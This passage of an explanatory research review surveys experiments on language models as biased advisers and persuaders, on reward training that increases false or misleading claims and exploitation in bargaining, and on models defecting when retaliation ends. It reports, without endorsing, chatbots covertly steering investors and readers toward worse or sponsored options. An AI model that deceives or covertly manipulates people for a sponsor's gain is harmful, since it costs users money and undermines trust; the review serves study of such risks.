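If models responded to messages as people do, researchers could use them to study persuasion without recruiting human receivers. Researchers still debate whether models reproduce, amplify or weaken human biases, according to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026). Wu and colleagues found that models ranked motivated speakers much as people did. But in their separate guessing task, models that reasoned step by step usually moved more than 60 percent of the way towards another player's answer, while people moved 34 to 37 percent.

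In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A model played the court and received the evidence in three rounds, in an order that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. After each round, it decided whether to convict. Without special instructions, the large models updated their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, but the order of the evidence affected their decisions, although it would not change a perfectly rational court's final verdict.

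The researchers then used equations to make the models imitate different human biases. One of these was Grether's model, in which

odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if the defendant were innocent. A rational court has α = 1 and β = 1. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the evidence, and the evidence has a strength of 4, this court puts the probability of guilt at 80 percent. A court that underreacts, with β = 0.5, puts it at 67 percent, and one that overreacts, with β = 2, puts it at 94 percent.

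Large models could follow such rules when the prompt described them, but small models often could not. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the small models for matching the equations, reduced one model's error by about a quarter on parameter values outside its training range.

To compare the models with real verdicts, Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β for each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. The stronger models matched the historical verdicts 4.7 to 9.1 percent better when the prompt included these values than when they were told to adopt a persona. Fitted equations can therefore make models more useful as substitutes for people, but researchers must first collect enough human decisions to estimate the parameters.

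The court experiment is also a poor test of trust. The evidence came in a fixed order and the sender made nothing up, so the model never had to judge whether a biased sender was lying. A model could imitate a court's use of evidence well and still trust cheap talk much more or less than a person would.

No published study appears to have measured language-model receivers against the Crawford-Sobel benchmark. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a statistical procedure as the receiver, not a language model. Researchers could do so by giving models the messages from Cai and Wang's experiment and comparing the models' earnings with those of the human receivers. At a bias of 4, the human receivers would have earned more by ignoring every message.

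## People advised by language models that have a conflict of interest

In three recent experiments, language models advised people who had money or goods at stake. The researchers picked an option at random and told the models to promote it. The results therefore measure how far people trust a biased adviser, but not how often a model would mislead someone on its own initiative.

### How far a chatbot can move choices

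Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave online investors a choice in which one option was always better. Each investor received 100 points in each of six periods. She first decided how many of them, x, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account without interest. She then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 points for each purchase and took 9 percent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 points and took 3 percent. The index affects both funds equally, so A is better whenever

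0.91(x − 2) > 0.97(x − 6)

which holds if x is below 66.7. For any larger amount B is better, however the index moves. Few people can see this at a glance, and only 63.7 percent of the 300 investors without advice chose the better fund.

Other investors had an adviser. Of these, 600 chatted with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to steer them subtly towards one provider, never recommend the other and never mention this commitment. The investors did not know about this instruction. Another 600 chatted with human participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they had to promote. In a smaller treatment, 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers took this role.

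In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. A follow-up study used DeepSeek-V3 and a partly different set of questions.

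The table shows how often people chose correctly in the two experiments. The last column averages the previous two, which is how often people can expect to choose correctly when the adviser is equally likely to promote either option.

| Adviser | No advice | Right option promoted | Wrong option promoted | Average with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds, GPT-5 mini | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
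| Funds, lay human | 63.7% | 80.1% | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| Funds, professional human | 63.7% | 82.2% | 38.4% | 60.3% |
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Quiz, human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Quiz, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The fund chatbot raised the share of good choices by 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Lay human advisers moved choices in the same directions, but by less. Professional advisers promoting the worse fund lowered the share almost as much as the chatbot did, and there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

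In the quiz, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by about 8 points. On the question types common to both quiz studies, DeepSeek was better than the human persuaders at misleading people, but not clearly better at guiding them to right answers.

### Whether following the advice was a mistake

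These effects show that the advice influenced people. Whether they trusted it too much depends on what they would have gained by ignoring it. The fund that the chatbot promoted was the better one only half of the time, so the recommendation alone contained no information about quality. An investor who always followed it would have been right 50 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent if she had relied on her own judgement. Investors chose the promoted fund 76 percent of the time, which is over-trust by the best-response benchmark.

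The average cost of this over-trust was small, however. Investors with the chatbot chose the better fund 60.8 percent of the time, and the difference of 3 points from those without advice could easily be chance. Blind trust would have cost more. Suppose a share m of investors took whatever the chatbot recommended and the rest chose as people do without advice. The two results for the chatbot would then differ by m, so m would be 0.53, and the average would be

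0.5m + 0.637(1 − m) = 0.56

Investors did somewhat better than this. They may have learned something from the chatbot's explanations, or the chatbot may have mostly swayed people who would otherwise have chosen badly.

Greubel and colleagues' breakdown supports the second explanation. Without advice, 87.7 percent of investors who had put in 67 points or more, for whom B was better, chose correctly. Only 28.1 percent of those who had put in less did so, perhaps because they looked only at the management fee, which is lower with B. The chatbot's advice, averaged over good and bad recommendations, lowered the share who chose correctly to 72 percent in the first group and raised it to 45 percent in the second.

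Trusting the chatbot was therefore a costly mistake for the first group. The second group would have done better by tossing a coin than by judging for themselves, so even random recommendations helped them. An investor could not tell which group she was in without solving the problem herself. The first group had higher financial literacy on average, yet fewer than half of them chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

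The quiz results show the same pattern. People would have scored 50 percent if they had always followed the persuader, and about 70 percent if they had ignored it. With Claude as the persuader, they averaged 68.8 percent, so the good and bad advice nearly cancelled out. DeepSeek lowered average accuracy more, by almost 5 points.

Outside the laboratory, an adviser with a conflict of interest need not promote the better option half of the time. If a share g of fund chatbots promoted the better fund, investors would gain from having one only when

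87.2g + 34.4(1 − g) > 63.7

which requires g to be above 55 percent. The figures for Claude in the quiz give the same threshold. A bank that earns more from its worse funds would probably fall well short of it.

### A choice with no right answer

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice that depends on taste. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Their software secretly picked a random fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the others chatted with one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

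| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

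People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference to how often people picked one, but telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the rate. The five models had similar effects. The last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Most people noticed none. When the chatbot was persuading openly but without labels, only 22 percent reported any bias, but they could usually say which books it had favoured.

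The models steered people toward sponsored books mostly without making demonstrably false statements. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others, while praise that nobody could check against the catalogue was 43 points more common. The models also added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did this more. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal.

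The experiment is stronger evidence that the chatbot influenced readers than that they trusted it too much. The software picked the sponsored book at random, so the chatbot's enthusiasm was no guide to whether the book suited the reader. But the software picked from the five books that best matched the chatbot's search, so a reader who took the sponsored one may have lost nothing.

To test whether participants had lost out, Salvi and colleagues offered each person $1 in place of the chosen book. Between 30 and 39 percent of people in each of the five conditions kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. The researchers conclude that the models genuinely convinced people, because people who had merely given in would have been more likely to take the dollar. But people made this choice while the sales talk was still fresh, and talk that misled them about a book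 would also have made them want to keep it. The conviction was also not very strong, since about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, people could choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three conditions with persuasion and by 1 point with the search engine. Roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book after persuasion changed their minds, which is some evidence that the persuasion had led them to overvalue it.

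### What disclosure changed

Greubel and colleagues told 600 more investors that the chatbot came from their bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which choice earned it.

The disclosure did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. When the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund, 90.0 percent of investors chose that fund, compared with 87.2 percent for the chatbot without a named sponsor. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, 35.2 percent and 34.4 percent, respectively, chose the better one. The margin of error for this second difference is about 8 points either way, so disclosure may have protected investors slightly, but it did not prevent most of the harm.

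This is stronger evidence of over-trust than the result for the unsponsored chatbot. Investors with no reason to suspect the unsponsored chatbot could reasonably expect honest help from it. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund without telling it to promote either, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 test cases. But an investor who knows the bank profits from one of the two funds should expect its chatbot to recommend that fund, even if the other is better. She should therefore give the recommendation less weight, yet on average investors did not.

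The investors with human advisers received a similar disclosure and followed the advice less. No group had a human adviser without the disclosure, so this does not show that people are more suspicious of a human's conflict of interest than of a chatbot's. The human advisers may have argued less well.

The bookshop labels were more informative because they identified the sponsored books, and participants had also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels than without. This difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so the labels could have had a modest effect or none. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes the comparison less reliable. They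 suggest that people treated the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot was arguing. In some conversations, the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment, by contrast, relied on messages less when the sender's bias was larger. One difference is that they could see how to correct for the bias. A homeowner who knows that the roofer's bias is 0.12 can subtract something from his figure, but an investor who learns that the bank will earn a bonus doesn't know how to adjust its recommendation. She can only discard it and solve the problem she wanted help with on her own.

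### Arguments, experience and stakes

People followed these advisers no more often than Gneezy's receivers followed a message. Gneezy's receivers did what the message recommended 78 percent of the time, while investors followed the fund chatbot 76 percent of the time and quiz takers followed Claude about two thirds of the time. But Gneezy's receivers had no other information. The investors could see both providers' fees, and many quiz takers knew some of the answers, so both groups had less reason to depend on the adviser.

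People may have trusted the advisers partly because the advisers gave arguments. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbot's advantage in winning over investors from 12.2 points to 2.2, but when style was also adjusted for, the advantage was 6.3 points. GPT-5 mini was in effect judging its own writing, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

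In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "completely", and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. However, DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. Neither research team varied the arguments alone, so the evidence that better arguments caused the difference is only suggestive.

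People may also bring trust from their everyday use of chatbots. About half of the investors who met a chatbot in the fund experiment used AI daily or almost daily. If those systems usually give sound answers, users learn to trust them as senders with no stake in the outcome, and that trust will mislead them when a company gives the same model a different aim. But the AI label cannot fully explain why people trust chatbots, because Claude was more persuasive than humans even though nobody told the quiz takers whether their partner was a human or an AI.

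People can also rate an adviser highly without acting differently after talking to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, which was not told to promote any amount, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. People rated the model as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. When advisers suggested an amount, the model and the humans suggested almost the same amount on average, so people who followed either would have given similar sums.

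Lack of experience with the particular adviser probably matters too. Investors made one choice and book buyers had one shopping session, so they had little chance to discover that the chatbot was biased. Quiz takers faced the same persuader ten times. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, though the decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers.

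Quiz takers seem to have become warier of Claude after it argued for an answer they were confident was wrong. Those who stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one had followed Claude 73 percent of the time before this happened and followed it 60 percent of the time afterwards. Some drop is expected because the period before the first such refusal cannot, by definition, contain any. But the same comparison for human persuaders showed a drop of only 1 percentage point, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop for Claude.

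Finally, the investors had little to lose. An investor who put in 100 points a period and chose the wrong fund gave up about 22 points on average, or 6 pence, and one who put in the minimum of 15 points gave up about 9 pence. The human advisers had £2.50 at stake, roughly 30 to 45 times as much. Higher stakes might make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could earn money for correct answers asked for AI advice less often. When they had it, they overrode it more often and were right more often. The AI in those experiments had no conflict of interest, so they don't show whether money would also make people better at resisting an adviser that is trying to mislead them.

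## What training on the payoff does to senders

The senders in most of these experiments were people with about an hour of practice or language models with no training in the game. A sender trained on the payoff instead plays many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it more. This could push it towards equilibrium, or towards exploiting receivers who trust too much.

### Two learners without a language

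Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had pairs of simple learning programs play the Crawford-Sobel game. The state was one of six evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The sender had six messages and the receiver had 11 actions. The sender kept a table with an estimated payoff for each message in each state, and the receiver kept one for each action after each message. After every round, each program updated the entry it had just used:

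new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

Condorelli and Furlan trained 1,000 pairs of programs at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. If a message with an estimated payoff of −0.10 earned −0.04, its estimate rose to −0.094. The programs favoured the options with the highest estimates but also tried others, less often as training went on. Pairs typically settled in under a million rounds.

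With only six states, full revelation is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. A sender who claims the next state up raises the action by 0.2, which overshoots his target by more than the truth undershoots it. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. The last informative equilibrium to disappear separates state 0 from the rest and leads to actions 0 and 0.6. It fails once the bias exceeds 0.3 because a sender in state 0 then prefers action 0.6 to action 0.

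| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | What the learners usually reached |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Full revelation | Full revelation |
| Up to 0.1 | Full revelation | Less informative equilibria as the bias rose |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Partial revelation | The most informative equilibrium or the second best |
| Above 0.3 | Babbling | Babbling |

Near the two thresholds, many pairs did not reach an exact equilibrium, but on average neither player could have gained more than about 0.00085 by switching strategy. Letting pairs experiment for longer brought the outcome closer to the most informative equilibrium.

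These programs did not overcommunicate, whereas Cai and Wang's human senders still revealed something about the state after 31 rounds, even when the bias was half the range of states. The programs had far more practice, no aversion to lying and no shared language to start from, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most. The programs also could not lie in Sobel's sense, because their messages had no accepted meaning.

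In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver learned from its own payoffs but still ended up earning less than it would have under babbling, while the sender earned more.

### A receiver who keeps up

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a similar learning sender, but their receiver always knew the sender's current behavior and best-responded to it. They proved that, for all but the smallest biases, a sender that keeps experimenting a little never settles on any equilibrium.

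In their simulations, with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for all the highest states. Below them, its messages revealed the state almost fully but kept changing. Senders in one state learned to use the message of a higher state, and senders in that higher state moved on to another message. The message that senders in the lowest state had abandoned then appeared only when senders experimented at random. The receiver treated that message as uninformative and responded with a middling action. This made the message attractive to senders in states near the middle, and the cycle continued.

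Both players earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. The sender kept trying to exaggerate, but the receiver immediately corrected for each new habit and so was not misled.

When Calvano and colleagues added either a small penalty for departing from a message's natural meaning or some receivers who took messages at face value, the sender learned to use messages with their natural meanings. They conjecture that communication would become less informative if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender. Condorelli and Furlan's results fit this conjecture, since their receivers had to learn by trial and error and their pairs communicated less. But their programs also gradually stopped experimenting, which may partly explain why the programs' behavior stabilized.

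### One step behind

The roofer example, without an upper limit on reports, shows why it matters how quickly the receiver adapts. At a bias of 0.12, a homeowner who takes the roofer's reports literally loses 0.0144 every time, while one who always knows the roofer's current reporting habit loses nothing.

Suppose the homeowner does learn, but he retrains after each of her corrections. He adds 0.12, she starts to subtract 0.12, he adds 0.24, she starts to subtract 0.24, and he adds 0.36. Each time, he adds 0.12 more than she subtracts, so she again loses 0.0144, as much as if she had never learned, even though she grows steadily more sceptical.

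Training on the payoff teaches a sender to respond to the receivers it trains with. The result is an equilibrium only if those receivers also end up best-responding to the sender.

### Persuading a fixed receiver

Researchers who train language models to persuade usually keep the receiver fixed. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to argue for claims from debate websites and similar sources. The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights frozen. It rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the sender's reward was the rise in that rating.

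The table shows the average rise after three rounds of argument, including for two receivers absent from the sender's training. The trained sender is the version trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Receiver | Untrained sender | Trained sender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Training made the sender more persuasive with all three receivers, so the gain did not come just from a quirk of one model. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than the training. The untrained sender moved Mistral over six times as far as it moved Llama.

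Cheng and You based their experiment on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and a rational receiver knows that rule. The receiver's belief in a claim cannot rise on average, because she expects the sender to argue for it and counts a weaker argument than expected against it. If she rounds her opinion to the nearest whole number, her average rating can rise by at most one point. Mistral's ratings rose by more than that even before the sender was trained, so by this standard it was too easily persuaded.

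Another model classified the arguments as relying mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of the claim, but the experiment did not check whether the arguments were true or the evidence was real. The trained sender may have learned to choose better evidence, to invent it, or both.

### False claims that win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured false claims. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who each voted for the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

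The prompts told the models to stay truthful. But the audience saw only the two messages, not the product description, biography or article they were based on, so it could not check for invented details. It also never learned from having believed them.

The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

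| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they get better at winning over an audience, and they report the increases in dishonesty as percentages of the original rate. The largest, 188.6 percent for Qwen's social media posts, corresponds to a rise from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. That rise is unlikely to be chance, but the increase for Qwen's sales pitches, from about 9 to 13, easily could be. The other large change was a decrease in Llama's false claims on social media, where it also won more often.

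The link was weaker still with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The models' gains in wins were mostly larger with this audience, but false claims in election messages did not increase on average, and false claims on social media fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Misleading sales pitches increased, as they had with the first audience.

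The results are good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful even when its prompt asks for the truth. They do not show that the false claims won the votes. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths from a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That change seems unlikely to attract readers, and it may be an error by a model that had learned to include more specific details.

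The gains extended from simulated audiences to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. They judged the pitches without using the products, so they too had no chance to discover a false claim.

### Bargaining for profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained models in a setting where a false message can directly raise a player's profit. A buyer and a seller bargain over an item such as a bag of rice. The buyer can buy it elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price in between benefits both. In each round, both players send a message and name a price. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two. In some versions, one player knows both outside prices, while the other knows only its own and the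 range in which the other player's falls.

The first test used five models that had not been trained on the payoff, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each playing with a copy of itself. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. The better-informed players averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The less-informed players averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

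The informed players gained no advantage from the misleading messages. They got only 28 to 42 percent of the gains from trade, although theory for similar games predicts they would get most of them. In about two thirds of bargains, their less-informed opponents opened with prices beyond the informed player's real limit and conceded from there, but the informed players did not hold out.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its share of the gains, either as the buyer or as the seller, against an untrained copy of itself. They used two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. The trained player knew both limits. Price changes in the table are shares of the gap between the two limits.

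| Trained player | Method | Change in price | Change in its honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The reward did not depend on honesty or deception, so the models became less honest purely from training for profit. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the most the item was worth to the buyer, who lost money on average. This cannot be an equilibrium, because the buyer knew its own limit and no claim about the seller's costs could make it worthwhile to pay more. The seller had learned to exploit a weakness in its untrained opponent.

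When the researchers removed the messages, the CISPO buyer's price advantage almost vanished, but the GRPO buyer's did not change. The CISPO seller still got high prices without messages, but it closed far fewer deals. In games where the buyer did not know the seller's limit, removing the messages cut the share of bargains that ended in a deal from 76 to 30 percent. Friendly words, whether or not they were false, seem to have helped the seller get bad offers accepted.

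### Training both sides

In a further experiment, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the buyer and seller together, with one set of weights playing both roles. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, whereas buyers should have become harder to exploit if learning protected receivers. With CISPO training and a seller who did not know the buyer's limit, the two sides together captured 83 percent of the possible gains, down from 90 percent, because they closed fewer deals. The seller's share rose by 0.15 and the buyer's fell by 0.22.

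The buyers' credulity ratings also rose slightly, by about 0.15, when neither side knew the other's limit. This is weak evidence of greater trust, because a second judging model often gave different credulity ratings, and in a small check GPT-5.2's ratings barely correlated with those of one of the researchers. The changes in price and profit do not depend on a judge.

This result does not contradict Condorelli and Furlan's. Their programs played a much simpler game until their strategies stopped changing, while the bargaining models may have been far from any stable outcome when training ended. The buyer's task was also different. A homeowner who believes an inflated report replaces too much of the roof, and she can tell from her loss that something was wrong. A buyer who believes a false claim about the seller's costs pays a higher price, but the item is worth the same to her, and she can't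 tell from her profit whether the claim was true.

The evidence that training on the payoff leads to equilibrium comes from simple programs paired with receivers that also learned, while the evidence that it leads to exploitation comes from small language models, mostly trained against receivers that could not learn. Researchers could separate the effect of the receiver from that of the game by training a language model as the sender in the Crawford-Sobel game, once with a fixed literal receiver and once with a receiver that learns from seeing the true state after every round. The sender should learn to add only the bias to the true state when the receiver is literal, but its reports should keep rising when the receiver learns.

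## Using the experiments to forecast AI honesty

Suppose a company earns more when customers pick the worse of two options, and it plans to let a language model advise them. A forecaster wants to know how often the model will tell the truth. Equilibrium analysis can't show which of two models is more honest, because it uses only the payoffs and what each player knows. When interests are opposed, it predicts that messages carry no information, whoever the sender is. In experiments, people and many models have told the truth more often than that, even though receivers' trust made lying profitable. How much more often depends on the sender, who may dislike lying, care about the receiver or fail to notice the profit.

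### A worked forecast

A sender gains from lying when (2p − 1)g > c, where p is the share of messages that receivers follow, g is what the sender gains if the receiver picks the wrong option, and c is the sender's lying cost. Suppose receivers follow 80 percent of messages. In a test where g is $1, only senders with a lying cost below 60 cents lie. If those senders make up 20 percent of all senders, 80 percent of messages are true.

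In real use the gain is $10, so every sender with a lying cost below $6 lies. If 60 percent of senders are below that line, only 40 percent of messages are true. Receivers who still follow 80 percent of messages choose correctly this often:

In the test: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

In real use: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44

The same arithmetic applies to a single model whose reluctance to lie varies between conversations. Equilibrium predicts 50 percent for both the test and real use. The figure for the test is higher, but the figure for real use is 44 percent, which is worse than customers would do by tossing a coin.

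The forecast also depends on how much customers trust the model. A sender with $10 to gain and a lying cost of $5 lies to receivers who follow 80 percent of messages but tells the truth to those who follow 70 percent, because a lie to them is worth only $4. A test with wary receivers can therefore make a model look more honest than it will be with trusting customers.

It is also unclear what a language model gains, since a prompt that promises it $10 pays it nothing. The forecaster has to assume that the model treats the stated payoff much as it would treat a sales target in real use, and no experiment has established what size of payoff is equivalent to a given target.

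### Human lies inside and outside the laboratory

*Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (Dai, Galeotti and Villeval, 2016) tested whether people's cheating in a laboratory task predicts their dishonesty elsewhere. The researchers recruited 279 public transport passengers in Lyon. Each passenger privately rolled a die with three equally likely colours and received €0, €3 or €5 depending on the colour they reported. The researchers later offered a new ticket in exchange for a validated one, which revealed who had paid for the journey. They also recruited some passengers who had just paid a fine for fare dodging.

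| Passengers | Reported the €5 colour | Estimated share who reported honestly |
|---|---|---|
| With a validated ticket | 46% | 40% |
| Without one | 64% | 18% |
| Just fined | 43% | 51% |

If everyone had reported honestly, 33 percent would have named the €5 colour, so both ticket holders and fare dodgers cheated, and fare dodgers cheated more. But a single report is weak evidence about the person who made it. Leaving out those who had just been fined, the percentages imply that 130 passengers reported the €5 colour and half of them had no valid ticket. About a third of the other 114 had none.

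The passengers who had just paid a fine cheated less than other fare dodgers. The fine may have made them more honest for a while, or people who turn up to pay a fine may be more honest to begin with.

Dai and colleagues also had the passengers play a game in which they decided whether to buy tickets for a fictional bus, and this time the experimenters could see each decision. Among the passengers without a valid ticket, those who admitted to dodging fares in real life skipped the fictional fare 55 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for those who said they never did. The two groups had reported the €5 colour equally often when nobody could check. The group that denied dodging fares had only 33 people, but the result suggests that some people cheat less when an experimenter can catch them.

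*Individual cheating in the lab* (Albertazzi, 2021) found a weaker link. At the University of Essex, 249 participants silently picked a colour from a long list shown for five seconds. They could then earn up to £5 by claiming that their colour was in one of three new lists. None of the new lists contained any colour from the first, so every such claim was false, and more than half of the participants made one. A few days later, they reported their own earnings to collect their pay, and could claim anything from £5 to £26. Those who had lied about the colour were no more likely to overstate their earnings. An ordinary die-roll task did predict overstatement, but only weakly.

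Other studies have found modest links. Albertazzi, Potters and Stoop found a correlation of 0.31 between success in a guessing game that allowed undetectable cheating and failure to report a €5 overpayment the researchers had made on purpose. A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. Cohn and Maréchal (2018) found that pupils who cheated in a laboratory task were more likely to disrupt lessons, skip homework and miss school, although these are breaches of rules more than lies.

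None of these studies used a sender-receiver game. Albertazzi points out that such games add strategic interaction, and that players know the experimenter can see their lies. The human evidence therefore supports forecasts about groups, for example that fare dodgers will cheat more than ticket holders, but not precise forecasts about an individual or about lying to a receiver.

### Changes between model generations

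A developer can replace a model within months, and its successor may behave differently, whereas a passenger tested in Lyon was probably much the same person a year later. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. In ten of the games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, players could cooperate or pursue their own interest at the group's expense.

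OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 percent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. Google's models became more cooperative, going from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four larger models, from two successive generations, all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. A forecaster who assumed that a new model would play like its predecessor would have been right about Anthropic's larger models but badly wrong about the other two series.

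Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller size class that cooperated 1.5 percent of the time. Between the two Mini models, the decline is eightfold. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so the decline may be confined to small models. That comparison is rough, because GPT-5.4 played only against fixed strategies, while the small models also played against each other. Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent with the larger models, and did not test alternative prompt wordings at scale.

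The final round of these games is especially relevant to forecasting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of cases in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed most of the difference between the two models. Many customers consult an adviser only once, so the final round may resemble real use more than the earlier rounds.

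Cooperative models are not necessarily honest, however. Affonso's 38 games included a cheap-talk game, but the paper gives no separate result for honesty. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of the 25 models, yet it broke every announcement it made in the first round of Shi and colleagues' version of Diner's Dilemma. Affonso's study is good evidence that some strategic habits change sharply between model generations, but whether honesty changes as much is an open question.

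### Recognising a test

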